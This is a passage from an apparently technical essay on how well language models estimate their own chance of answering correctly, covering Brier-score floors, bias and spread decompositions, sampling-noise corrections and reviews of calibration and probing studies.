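Srinivasan's premise about similar situations is harder to apply to language models. The closest parallel to the slow morning may be training. Suppose researchers save a copy of a model after every small training step while it learns the answer to the musical question, and p rises gradually from 0 to 1. Neighboring copies have nearly the same weights, so they would presumably give nearly the same self-estimates. If knowing starts at p = 0.5, a copy with p = 0.501 would report "I know" about as often as a copy with p = 0.499. The first copy's "I know" would be true, but too unreliable to count as knowledge.

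Two questions with p = 0.499 and p = 0.501 may have nothing else in common. The model might have a strong signal that it knows the answer to one but no such signal for the other. The margin-for-error premise therefore requires both similar values of p and a similar basis for the model's judgments about the two questions.

The argument also doesn't imply that a graded self-estimate must be poor at p = 0.5. Williamson distinguishes outright belief from probability. In his example, someone knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black ball, and assigns a 99% chance to drawing red. If the ball is black, she hasn't been unreliable, because she never believed outright that it would be red. Similarly, a model that gives a self-estimate of 0.5 for a question it answers correctly half the time has made no mistake.

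The noisy-signal model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the language model reports its signal as a number instead of comparing it with a threshold, and rounds values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With σ = 0.15, the mean squared error of its estimate of p is about 0.022 at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It shrinks only near the ends of the scale, to about 0.011 at p = 0 and p = 1, because rounding removes half of the deviations there. So the same signal that produced yes/no errors only near the boundary would give numerical estimates that are about equally accurate across most of the scale.

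The boundary also doesn't have to be at 0.5. If knowing an answer means getting it right at least 95% of the time, and the model's threshold is also 0.95, it will misjudge whether it knows the answer on only about 0.1% of questions with p = 0.5. But it will report not knowing 37% of the questions that it always answers correctly. The yes/no errors cluster near the boundary, which researchers choose when they define "know".

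All of this assumes that the model has an internal signal that tracks p and uses it in its reports. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model writes that it is uncertain, it may only be imitating how people write in similar contexts. The paper cites an experiment in which models predicted their own grammatical judgments no better than another model with equivalent knowledge did. If self-estimates work this way, errors should depend on how a question sounds and should not cluster near a boundary. For example, a model might deny knowing an obscure-sounding fact that it always gets right.

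Agolli cites evidence that models have useful internal signals but don't fully use them in their self-reports. In one experiment, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when researchers asked the model. In another, Gemma 3 12B was very sensitive to contrary advice when its confidence was low, but abruptly became resistant above a certain confidence level. That looks like a threshold, but it governs whether the model changes its answer, so experiments on when models decline to answer are a more direct test.

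Errors can also be concentrated for reasons unrelated to a boundary in p. Agolli constructs an example with 1,000 conclusions that a usually reliable evaluator has flagged as badly reasoned. The agent's self-assessment is correct for 920 of them. In 101 cases, however, the agent keeps a conclusion despite a negative self-assessment, and 57 of those self-assessments are wrong. The agent decides what to keep using a signal unavailable to its self-assessment, so the cases where the decision and the self-assessment disagree include many of the self-assessment's mistakes. Finding that errors are concentrated in one group of questions is therefore only weak evidence for the noisy-threshold model.

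### People judging their own test performance

Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, found a hint of the same pattern in people. The analysis covered 272 online participants in a 20-question test of verbal analogies. Before the test, they tried three sample questions, saw the correct answers, and then voted on whether a bonus should go to the better-scoring half or be decided by a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. People who expected to beat the median should have voted for the test, and the others for the lottery.

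Protte counted a vote as accurate if it matched the half in which the person later scored. Votes were accurate for 90% of people who had got no sample questions right, 59% of those with one right, 64% with two and 73% with all three. People with middling results on the samples judged themselves less accurately than those at either extreme, but the evidence is weak. The reported percentages imply that only ten people got none right, and if the four groups were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear about 12% of the time. Also, 36% of the people whose votes counted as inaccurate gave reasons that had little to do with self-assessment, such as fairness.

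Even a clear dip in the middle wouldn't show that average performers know themselves less well. Someone who gets each question right with probability 0.65 will average 13 out of 20, close to the participants' average of 12.8. But about half the time, luck alone will move that person's score at least two points away from 13, and they couldn't predict when this would happen even if they knew their exact ability.

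## How much error on intermediate questions is unavoidable?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and estimates that rate perfectly. Its estimate before answering is 0.5, which will be off by 0.5 whether the answer turns out right or wrong. No better estimate is possible, because the result depends on random word choices that haven't been made yet. Even a model that estimates its own accuracy perfectly will therefore have some error on intermediate questions, and only error beyond that amount is a failure of self-evaluation.

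### The floor

A model that has to give a yes/no forecast of whether its next answer will be right does best by predicting "right" when p, its accuracy on the question, is above 0.5, and "wrong" when p is below 0.5. This forecast is still wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is 5% at p = 0.05, 30% at p = 0.3 and 50% at p = 0.5.

A numerical self-estimate does better but follows the same pattern. Suppose the model gives the self-estimate c = p. With probability p its answer is right and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p its answer is wrong and the squared error is p². The expected squared error is

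p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can get on an event with probability p is p(1 − p). It is 0.0475 at p = 0.05, rises to 0.25 at p = 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. *Darts Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a fair coin, where a forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance has the probability exactly right but still has a Brier score of 0.25.

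A Brier score of 0.25 is therefore ambiguous. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as the chance score for a choice between two options, since a model with no information can get it by always giving 0.5. But it is also the best possible score on a set of questions that all have p = 0.5. When p is close to 0, a good Brier score can be easy to get. They found that Brier scores for P(True) didn't improve with model size on programming tasks, because the small models' programs were almost always wrong and failure was easy to predict.

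AUROC has a similar limit. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model answers each question once, setting c = p on every question gives an average squared error of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.83. No estimate made before answering can achieve a lower average error or a higher AUROC.

Labelling each question as known or unknown doesn't remove this error. With the cut-off at p = 0.5, a question with p = 0.45 is labelled 0, so a model that correctly gives 0.45 still gets a squared error of 0.2025.

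The floor on a real test depends on how many intermediate questions the test contains. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. They estimated the average of p(1 − p) by multiplying each measured pass rate by one minus itself, then scaling the result up by 5/4 because with five runs it is a fifth too low on average. For the median model, about 74% of the variance in single results came from differences between problems and 26% from randomness between runs of the same problem.

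If a model gives its average accuracy as its self-estimate on every problem, its Brier score equals the total variance. Knowing p exactly for each problem would remove 74% of that score, and the other 26% is the floor. Across models, the floor's share ranged from 5% to 41%. That share was fairly low because the average model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The temperature was also only 0.3, and a higher one would probably raise the floor. At temperature 0 the floor disappears, because every p is then 0 or 1.

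### Adding bias and spread

For a self-estimate c that differs from p, the expected squared error on one question is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average of (c − p)² among questions with the same p is bias² + spread, so for estimates made before answering,

expected squared error = bias² + spread + floor.

This is a special case of a formula that J. F. Yates published in 1982. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes the Brier score as the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes, plus the squared difference between their averages. Among questions with the same p, the variance of the outcomes is the floor. The covariance for these questions is zero if the model gives its estimate before it answers, because the estimate then carries no information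 about which answer the model will produce.

A model that reasons before giving its estimate can violate this last condition. If it then answers in the same conversation, a mistake in its reasoning could lower both the estimate and the chance of a right answer. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the estimate against answers from fresh conversations.

Similar totals can be made up of very different components. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models trained to forecast, each with a different scoring rule as the reward, and used a related method to split their improvement in Brier score into bias, information and noise. The model rewarded with the Brier score gained the most from better information and little from lower noise, while the model rewarded with a logarithmic score gained a comparatively large amount from lower noise.

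### Four imaginary models

Four simple models show what each hypothesis about self-evaluation errors predicts.

- The perfect model gives c = p.
- The overconfident model gives c = p + 0.2, capped at 1. It represents the general-overconfidence hypothesis.
- The compressed model gives c = 0.4 + 0.5p, so its self-estimates range only from 0.4 to 0.9. It represents the hard-question hypothesis.
- The noisy yes/no model represents the middle-band hypothesis. As in the earlier noisy-signal example, it reports 1 if p plus normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.15) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

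| Model | p | Bias | Bias² | Spread | Floor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Overconfident | 0.05 | +0.200 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |
| | 0.5 | +0.200 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2900 |
| | 0.95 | +0.050 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| Compressed | 0.05 | +0.375 | 0.1406 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1881 |
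| | 0.5 | +0.150 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2725 |
| | 0.95 | −0.075 | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0531 |
| Noisy yes/no | 0.05 | −0.049 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.0475 | 0.0512 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |
| | 0.95 | +0.049 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.0475 | 0.0512 |

All four models have their highest total error at p = 0.5. So if a study scores self-estimates against single answers, finding the largest errors on intermediate questions is compatible with every hypothesis and with perfect self-knowledge.

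The models differ only in their error above the floor, which is bias² + spread. For the overconfident model, this error is 0.04 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, and close to zero at p = 0.95, where the cap leaves little room for overconfidence. For the compressed model, it is about six times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. For the noisy yes/no model, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and below 0.004 at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95.

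A graph of average bias would not show the noisy yes/no model's errors. At p = 0.5, half of its reports are too high by 0.5 and half are too low by 0.5, so the average bias is zero even though the errors are largest there.

The compressed model's bias is zero at p = 0.8, where its line, c = 0.4 + 0.5p, crosses c = p. The model is overconfident below that point and underconfident above it. A researcher who defined intermediate questions as those with p between 0.7 and 0.9 would find the model least biased on them, but the location of the crossing is unrelated to a knowledge boundary.

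Much of the noisy yes/no model's error comes from having to say yes or no. At p = 0.5, a report of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, however good the signal is. A model that always claimed to know would have the same total error, with a bias² of 0.25 and no spread. If the noisy model reported its signal as a number instead, its error would be only about 0.022 above the floor, so results from yes/no tests and numerical estimates aren't directly comparable.

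The ends of the scale also affect the comparison. At p = 0.05 a self-estimate can be too high by as much as 0.95, while at p = 0.5 it can't be off by more than 0.5 in either direction. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) points out that random errors at the ends of a scale can go only one way. Noise alone can therefore produce a small hard-easy effect. For example, if a model's numerical estimates equal p plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, clipped to the range 0 to 1, the model will be overconfident by 0.06 on average at p = 0 and underconfident by 0.06 at p = 1.

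### A calibrated model can look compressed

A model can produce compressed estimates for a good reason, namely that it can't tell exactly how hard a question is.

Suppose half the questions are hard (p = 0.05) and half are easy (p = 0.95), and a model can tell which kind it faces 80% of the time. When a question looks easy, the right self-estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. When it looks hard, the right estimate is 0.23. A model that gives these numbers is perfectly calibrated. Yet its average self-estimate is 0.34 on the hard questions, a bias of +0.29, and 0.66 on the easy ones, a bias of −0.29.

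Research on perception has found the same thing. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* explains that confidence doesn't match accuracy when an experimenter sorts trials by something the decision maker can't observe, such as how clearly a cloud of dots is moving in one direction. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* fitted a model of this kind to monkeys' decisions. The model averages over all possible strengths of the stimulus, and it is overconfident on difficult trials and underconfident on easy ones.

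So a bias that changes with p doesn't prove that a language model uses its information badly. The spread helps tell the two cases apart. In the example, the spread is 0.047 in both groups because some hard questions look easy and some easy ones look hard. The compressed model in the table, by contrast, has no spread.

### Judging a particular answer

P(True) can beat the floor, because the model gives it after seeing the answer. The covariance in Yates's formula is then no longer zero:

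expected squared error = bias² + spread + floor − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is positive if right answers tend to get higher self-estimates than wrong answers to questions with the same p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the answers are then all wrong or all right. Intermediate questions are therefore the only ones where looking at the answer can add information beyond p.

In the musical example, p is 2/3. Suppose the model gives a P(True) of 0.9 to *Sunset Boulevard* and 0.2 to any other show. Its average self-estimate is 2/3, so it has no bias. The spread is 0.109, the floor is 0.222 and twice the covariance is 0.311, which leaves a total of 0.020, less than a tenth of the floor. The spread here comes from the model distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, whereas the same spread in estimates made before answering would only have added error.

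If a model always gives one value to right answers and a value lower by g to wrong ones, the formula simplifies to

expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)(1 − g)².

A gap of 0.5 removes three-quarters of the floor, a gap of 1 removes all of it, and a gap of 0 removes none. A negative gap, where wrong answers get higher estimates than right ones, makes the error larger than the floor.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) derives that the Brier score on a whole test is a linear function of accuracy if confidence in right answers always follows one distribution and confidence in wrong answers always follows another. The same algebra applies to questions grouped by p. If confidence is 0.9 in right answers and 0.2 in wrong ones, the expected squared error falls linearly from 0.04 at p = 0 to 0.01 at p = 1, with no peak at intermediate p.

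That assumption is strong, because it requires wrong answers to be equally easy to recognize on questions the model nearly always gets right and questions it never gets right. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its decision boundary for validity, which would make them harder to judge than answers from someone else. If this happens mostly on intermediate questions, part of the hump will reappear.

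*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) provides some evidence that the covariance is positive in practice. It scored each task's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, then compared right and wrong attempts only between tasks with the same score. The average AUROCs of three confidence scores were 0.74 to 0.79 in these comparisons and 0.77 to 0.84 when all attempts were included. However, other models' success is a crude proxy for p, and this model's success rate could still vary a lot among tasks with the same score. Some of the remaining AUROC may reflect that variation rather than an ability to judge a particular attempt.

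### Noise in the measured p

Researchers can remove the floor from estimates made before answering by comparing c with p instead of with a single outcome, but they have to estimate p from a limited number of answers. With k independent answers, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, and this adds to the measured error:

average measured squared error = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/k.

With one answer, the extra term is the whole floor. With eight, it is 0.031 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.05, so a perfect model would again appear to be worst in the middle. The value at p = 0.5 is also larger than the compressed model's real error of 0.0225. With 100 answers, the number Yang and colleagues used, the extra term is never more than 0.0025, which is negligible next to the gap of 0.166 that remained on TriviaQA after they corrected Qwen3-8B's stated confidence.

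Calibration measures have a similar problem. *T-Cal* (2022) notes that the usual estimate of squared calibration error is above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyzes a correction that subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise. For self-estimates, one can subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) from each question's squared error, where p̂ is the share of the k sampled answers that were right. This correction is right on average for any group of questions, as long as the researcher didn't use the same answers to choose the group.

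### Sorting by a noisy measurement

Studies of intermediate questions usually choose the group with the same answers they use to measure accuracy. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of answering each question in a set correctly, and it correctly estimates that chance as 0.5. With eight answers per question, about 14% of the questions will have two or fewer right answers, with an average measured accuracy of 0.22. The model will look overconfident by 0.28 on these "hard" questions. Another 14% will have six or more right answers, and the model will look underconfident by 0.28 on these "easy" ones. These gaps are due to regression to the mean. The questions landed in the extreme groups by luck, and new answers would bring the accuracy of both groups back to about 0.5.

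In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle proves a general version of this for people taking tests. Someone who gives the exact probability of being right on every item still shows a hard-easy effect across tests. Overconfidence is average confidence minus measured accuracy, so bad luck lowers accuracy and raises overconfidence by the same amount.

Merkle then adds random noise to the person's reports and assumes that the items on all the tests come from one pool. These assumptions guarantee a hard-easy effect whenever the variance of the noise is smaller than the average floor, which is the average of p(1 − p). If the probabilities are spread evenly, the average floor is 0.167, while published estimates of the noise in people's reports are about 0.015 to 0.03. Psychologists still dispute whether such artifacts explain the whole effect.

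Klayman, Soll and colleagues (*Overconfidence*, 1999) warned that some common analyses mix psychological effects with unavoidable statistical ones. To separate the two, they divided the questions into two sets and used one to measure a topic's difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues applied this method to 17 samples of general-knowledge answers from their own laboratory. Before the split, overconfidence fell by 0.63 for each unit increase in accuracy. After the split it fell by 0.42, and when they also corrected for the ends of the scale, it fell by 0.20. The last figure was not statistically different from zero, but it was also quite imprecise because there were so few samples.

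### Splitting the answers

With language models, researchers can split the answers to each question instead of splitting the questions. The procedure needs three independent sets of answers. They use one set to sort the questions by difficulty, and measure accuracy separately in the other two, which gives the estimates p₁ and p₂. They then average

(c − p₁)(c − p₂)

over all the questions in a group. Write p₁ = p + e₁ and p₂ = p + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the sampling errors. The product is then

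(c − p)² − (c − p)(e₁ + e₂) + e₁e₂.

The two errors are independent and average zero, so the last two terms also average to zero, leaving (c − p)². Squaring c − p₁ instead would have left an e₁² term, which is never negative and so doesn't cancel on average. The average of c − p₁ gives the group's bias, and subtracting the square of that bias from the average product gives the spread of c − p within the group.

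Suppose the 30 answers to the musical question fall into three sets of ten, with seven, five and eight right. The first set puts the question in the group with measured accuracy around 0.7. If the model's self-estimate was 0.6, the product is (0.6 − 0.5)(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.02. A single product can be negative, unlike a squared error, and only the average of the products is meaningful. For a perfect model at p = 0.5, the product has a standard deviation of 0.025 per question with sets of ten. Over 1,000 questions, the average would typically be within 0.001 of zero, precise enough to detect the compressed model's 0.0225.

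Self-estimates based on agreement among sampled answers need a separate set of samples from the one used to measure accuracy. Otherwise, the same lucky answers would raise both the self-estimate and the measured accuracy.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used this kind of split for a different problem. They placed irrelevant text, such as strings of made-up words, before 1,690 questions and measured how much GPT-5.4's accuracy on each one changed. In the raw data, accuracy seemed to change much more on questions with a higher p(1 − p). When they measured p(1 − p) on one set of answers and the squared change as a product of two independent estimates, the rank correlation between the two fell to 0.21.

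Zhang and colleagues also checked what happens when the same answers are used both to select the questions and to measure the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5.5 appeared to lose 16.9 percentage points of accuracy on the 10% of questions where the irrelevant text lowered accuracy most. When they selected the questions using half of the answers and measured the loss using the other half, the loss was 5.3 points.

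Splitting the data makes each set smaller, so the measurements are noisier and real relationships look weaker. Zhang and colleagues estimated that even a perfect relationship would have shown a correlation of only about 0.43 in their split data, so the relationship behind their 0.21 is stronger than it seems. The sorting is also still imprecise, and a group with a measured accuracy of about 0.5 will include questions with a true p of 0.3 or 0.7. The method gives the right average error for the questions in the group, but because their true p varies, a narrow peak in error around p = 0.5 would look lower and wider than it is.

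A task with known probabilities avoids both the noise and the sorting problem. Michael and colleagues built one called LifeEval. A model sees a person's sex and age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess, so c − p has no sampling error. But p here describes how unpredictable human lifespans are, and a model could judge that well but be poor at judging which facts it can recall.

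## Where do estimates made before answering go wrong?

An estimate made before answering directly tests whether a model can predict p, the share of its answers to a question that are correct. Most work on such estimates goes back to the P(IK) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and is long out of date, but researchers still use versions of their method.

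### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in the TriviaQA training set. The prompt included ten other trivia questions with answers so that the model would reply in the right format. They turned each sampled answer into a training example that paired the question with the label "I know" if the answer was right or "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers, like the one about the Lloyd Webber musical, therefore appeared 20 times with "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

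These conflicting labels teach the model to give a graded estimate. If a share p of a question's labels are "I know", the average training loss for a self-estimate c is

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = p. For the musical question, the best output is 0.67.

The estimate came from a value head, an extra output that converts the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability. The researchers trained the head together with the rest of the model. They also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

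They trained P(IK) first on trivia alone, then on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model fills in a passage's missing last word. Neither training set included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
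| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. On other tasks, its ranking of questions held up better than its calibration. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia questions, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was worse, so many of its estimates were in the right order but had the wrong values. On LAMBADA, it gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5.

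The model was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks. On GSM8K, it was mostly underconfident after training on trivia but became overconfident after training on all four tasks, so overconfidence isn't a fixed trait of the model, at least for trained estimates. The improvement in the GSM8K Brier score means less than it seems to, because the model failed most of these problems and could score well just by giving low estimates.

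P(IK) also responded to hints it had never been trained on. When Kadavath and colleagues added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, P(IK) generally rose with the length of the hint. Hints taken from the model's own failed attempts gave lower estimates than good hints, but were still partly misleading. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK).

### What a cut at 0.5 hides

The training labels reflected how large p was, but the scores in the table depend only on whether p is above 0.5. For their histograms of P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues also split the questions into two groups by p, at 0.5 for most tasks and at 0.25 for GSM8K, where few problems had p above 0.5.

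Two models with opposite weaknesses can get nearly the same score this way. Suppose a test has 40 questions with p = 0, 40 with p = 1, 10 with p = 0.4 and 10 with p = 0.6.

- Model X gives perfect estimates on the 80 easy and hard questions. On the 20 intermediate ones it gives 0 or 1 at random, half of each in both groups.
- Model Y gives the exact p on all 20 intermediate questions. It gets eight of the others backwards, giving 0 to four questions with p = 1 and 1 to four questions with p = 0.

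With the cut at 0.5, both models have an AUROC of 0.90. Model Y, which is perfect on intermediate questions, has a slightly worse Brier score than Model X (0.11 versus 0.10). An AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA is compatible with either pattern.

The good calibration on trivia doesn't settle the matter either, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out among questions that get the same P(IK).

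P(IK) was well calibrated overall, but any errors on the hardest trivia questions must have been overconfident and any on the easiest underconfident, because errors at the ends of the scale can go only one way. The published scores don't show how large the errors were on questions in between.

### Errors plotted against accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, plotted trained self-estimates against per-question accuracy (p) for ten fairly small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the researchers could read p from the probability that a model assigned to the right option. This let them sort questions by p without sampling noise.

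They trained each model to predict p before answering, then tested it on subjects it hadn't seen in training. For the medical question set MedMCQA, for example, they held out ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with p (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, averaged over all models and question sets.

The plot for Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA is U-shaped. Self-estimates were accurate when p was high, slightly too low when p was intermediate, and much too high on many questions with p near 0. They never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing, although p was often lower. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern on medical and general science questions. On this evidence, the bias is largest on questions that a model reliably gets wrong, as the hard-question hypothesis predicts, and small at intermediate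 p.

This seems to happen because the models learned to estimate how consistent their answers were. Yax and colleagues define output consistency as one minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options to the largest possible entropy. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the self-estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with p. Some invented examples show how consistency and p can differ on a question with four options.

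| Probability of the right option (p) | Probabilities of the wrong options | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.10 |

A model that bases its estimates on consistency can't distinguish the first question from the second. It will also give different estimates for the last two, although both have p = 0.5. Relying on consistency should therefore produce large bias when p is near 0 and some spread at intermediate p. The fitted curve in the plot shows the average estimate at each p, so it shows bias better than spread.

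Sometimes a model can do no better than base its estimate on how consistently it picks an answer. Suppose a model picks one option with near certainty on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. If it can't distinguish those 80 from the other 20, estimating a 0.8 chance of being right on every question minimizes the squared error. This estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it is too low by 0.2 on the 80 questions the model gets right and too high by 0.8 on the 20 it gets wrong, which account for four-fifths of the squared error.

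Arithmetic was an exception. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates on held-out arithmetic questions correlated with p at 0.99. The test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications, so the model had been trained on its own results for very similar questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the estimates again followed consistency. Across all the question sets, estimates tracked accuracy better the closer a question was to the training data. The models also learned to estimate consistency early in training and accuracy only later. This may partly explain why, in 2022, P(IK) trained on trivia worked well on trivia but much less well elsewhere.

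The U shape might look different on open-ended questions. A model that doesn't know an answer often produces many different wrong ones, and this low consistency would correctly suggest a low p. The large errors would be limited to questions on which the model keeps repeating the same mistake. There seems to be no comparable plot of the largest recent models on open-ended questions, with p measured from sampled answers.

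### Reading an estimate from hidden states

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier, or probe, on its hidden states, the internal activations it computes while reading the question. Aijaz and colleagues took 5,000 of their obscure Arabic and English facts per model, half known and half unknown, and trained a linear probe on the state just before the model started to answer. The AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for the larger Gemma-4-31B. Question length gave an AUROC of at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60, so the probes weren't relying only on those features.

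However, both the training and the test data left out the weak facts, those with two to five right answers out of eight. They also included only the unknown facts with no right answers. The probes therefore only had to separate the two ends of the scale.

The same signal would do much worse at separating questions whose values of p are closer together. Suppose it equals p plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, and it separates questions with p = 0.9 from questions with p = 0 with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC for separating p = 0.9 from p = 0.5 would then be only about 0.73. Aijaz and colleagues leave the test with weak facts to future work, so their results neither support nor contradict the middle-band hypothesis.

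Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues kept the intermediate questions in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). They trained linear probes on models' hidden states to predict p, the model's chance of answering correctly, on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. They measured p from 50 answers per problem for Qwen models and five for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The rank correlation between predicted and measured p was 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Probes trained on the same hidden states to predict how hard the problems were for students reached 0.83 to 0.87.

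The falling correlations suggest that a model's state before it starts reasoning predicts the result less well when it reasons for longer. Some of the decline may be a measurement problem, though. As accuracy rises, more problems get five right answers out of five, and with so few samples, much of the remaining variation in measured p is noise. In a separate test of predicting whether the most common of five answers was right, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high, while accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so at least some of the information remained.

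Some methods need no training. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, then measure the probability of "Yes". Their refinement, Internal Confidence, calculates this probability at different layers of the model and for the last few words of the prompt, then takes a weighted average, with the most weight on the last layer and the last word.

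For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from 2024, the plain version had an AUROC of 0.65 on trivia, 0.61 on science questions and only 0.53 on GSM8K. Internal Confidence did about as well as the plain version on the first two. Chen and colleagues count a question as known if the model's answer at temperature 0 is right, so their tests have no intermediate questions.

### Are recent models too confident before they answer?

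Barkan and colleagues found that every model they asked to predict its success on programming tasks was overconfident. Results for newer models on other tasks are less uniform. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave four models questions with varying amounts of evidence, such as a patient's history alone or with an X-ray. They asked each model whether the information was enough to answer correctly, and used its probability of choosing to answer rather than seek more information as the self-estimate. They compared this estimate with the share of correct answers out of ten.

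Models are not always overconfident before answering. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, two medical and one based on Wikipedia, but Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Qwen3.5-4B was overconfident on one and underconfident on two. The wording of the prompt may matter, since a model could decline to call the evidence sufficient even when it would probably guess right. Barkan and colleagues instead asked directly for a probability of success.

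Partial evidence was one cause of overly high estimates. Some of the Wikipedia questions required three facts in sequence. When Li and colleagues supplied only the first two, the model's average self-estimate was 0.71, but only 6% of its answers were right. Training the model to predict its measured accuracy lowered the average estimate to 0.16.

One of their medical cases, about a newborn with Hirschsprung disease (a bowel disorder), shows estimates at several levels of p. The answering model is Qwen3.5-9B.

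| Evidence shown | Share of ten answers correct | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model's estimates were nearly certain regardless of the question. After training, its estimate was off by about 0.1 at intermediate difficulty and by 0.3 where the model was usually wrong. This is a single case with ten answers per row, so it only illustrates the kind of error that can remain after training.

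Even after training, the squared gap between the self-estimate and measured accuracy, averaged over the four models, was between 0.09 and 0.11 on each set of questions. Noise from using only ten answers accounts for less than 0.01 of that. The typical error in estimating p was therefore about 0.3, which is large at any level of difficulty. These averages combine hard, intermediate and easy questions, so they can't show where the error was greatest.

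All these comparisons apply to models that don't reason before giving the estimate. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for their single-step programming tasks because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. Both Li and colleagues and Yax and colleagues also tested models without reasoning. The results may not hold for models that people normally use with reasoning on.

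### Self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty?

A model could make good estimates just by recognizing hard questions, without knowing anything about itself. This would work well on questions that almost every model gets right or almost every model gets wrong, but it would fail on questions where models differ.

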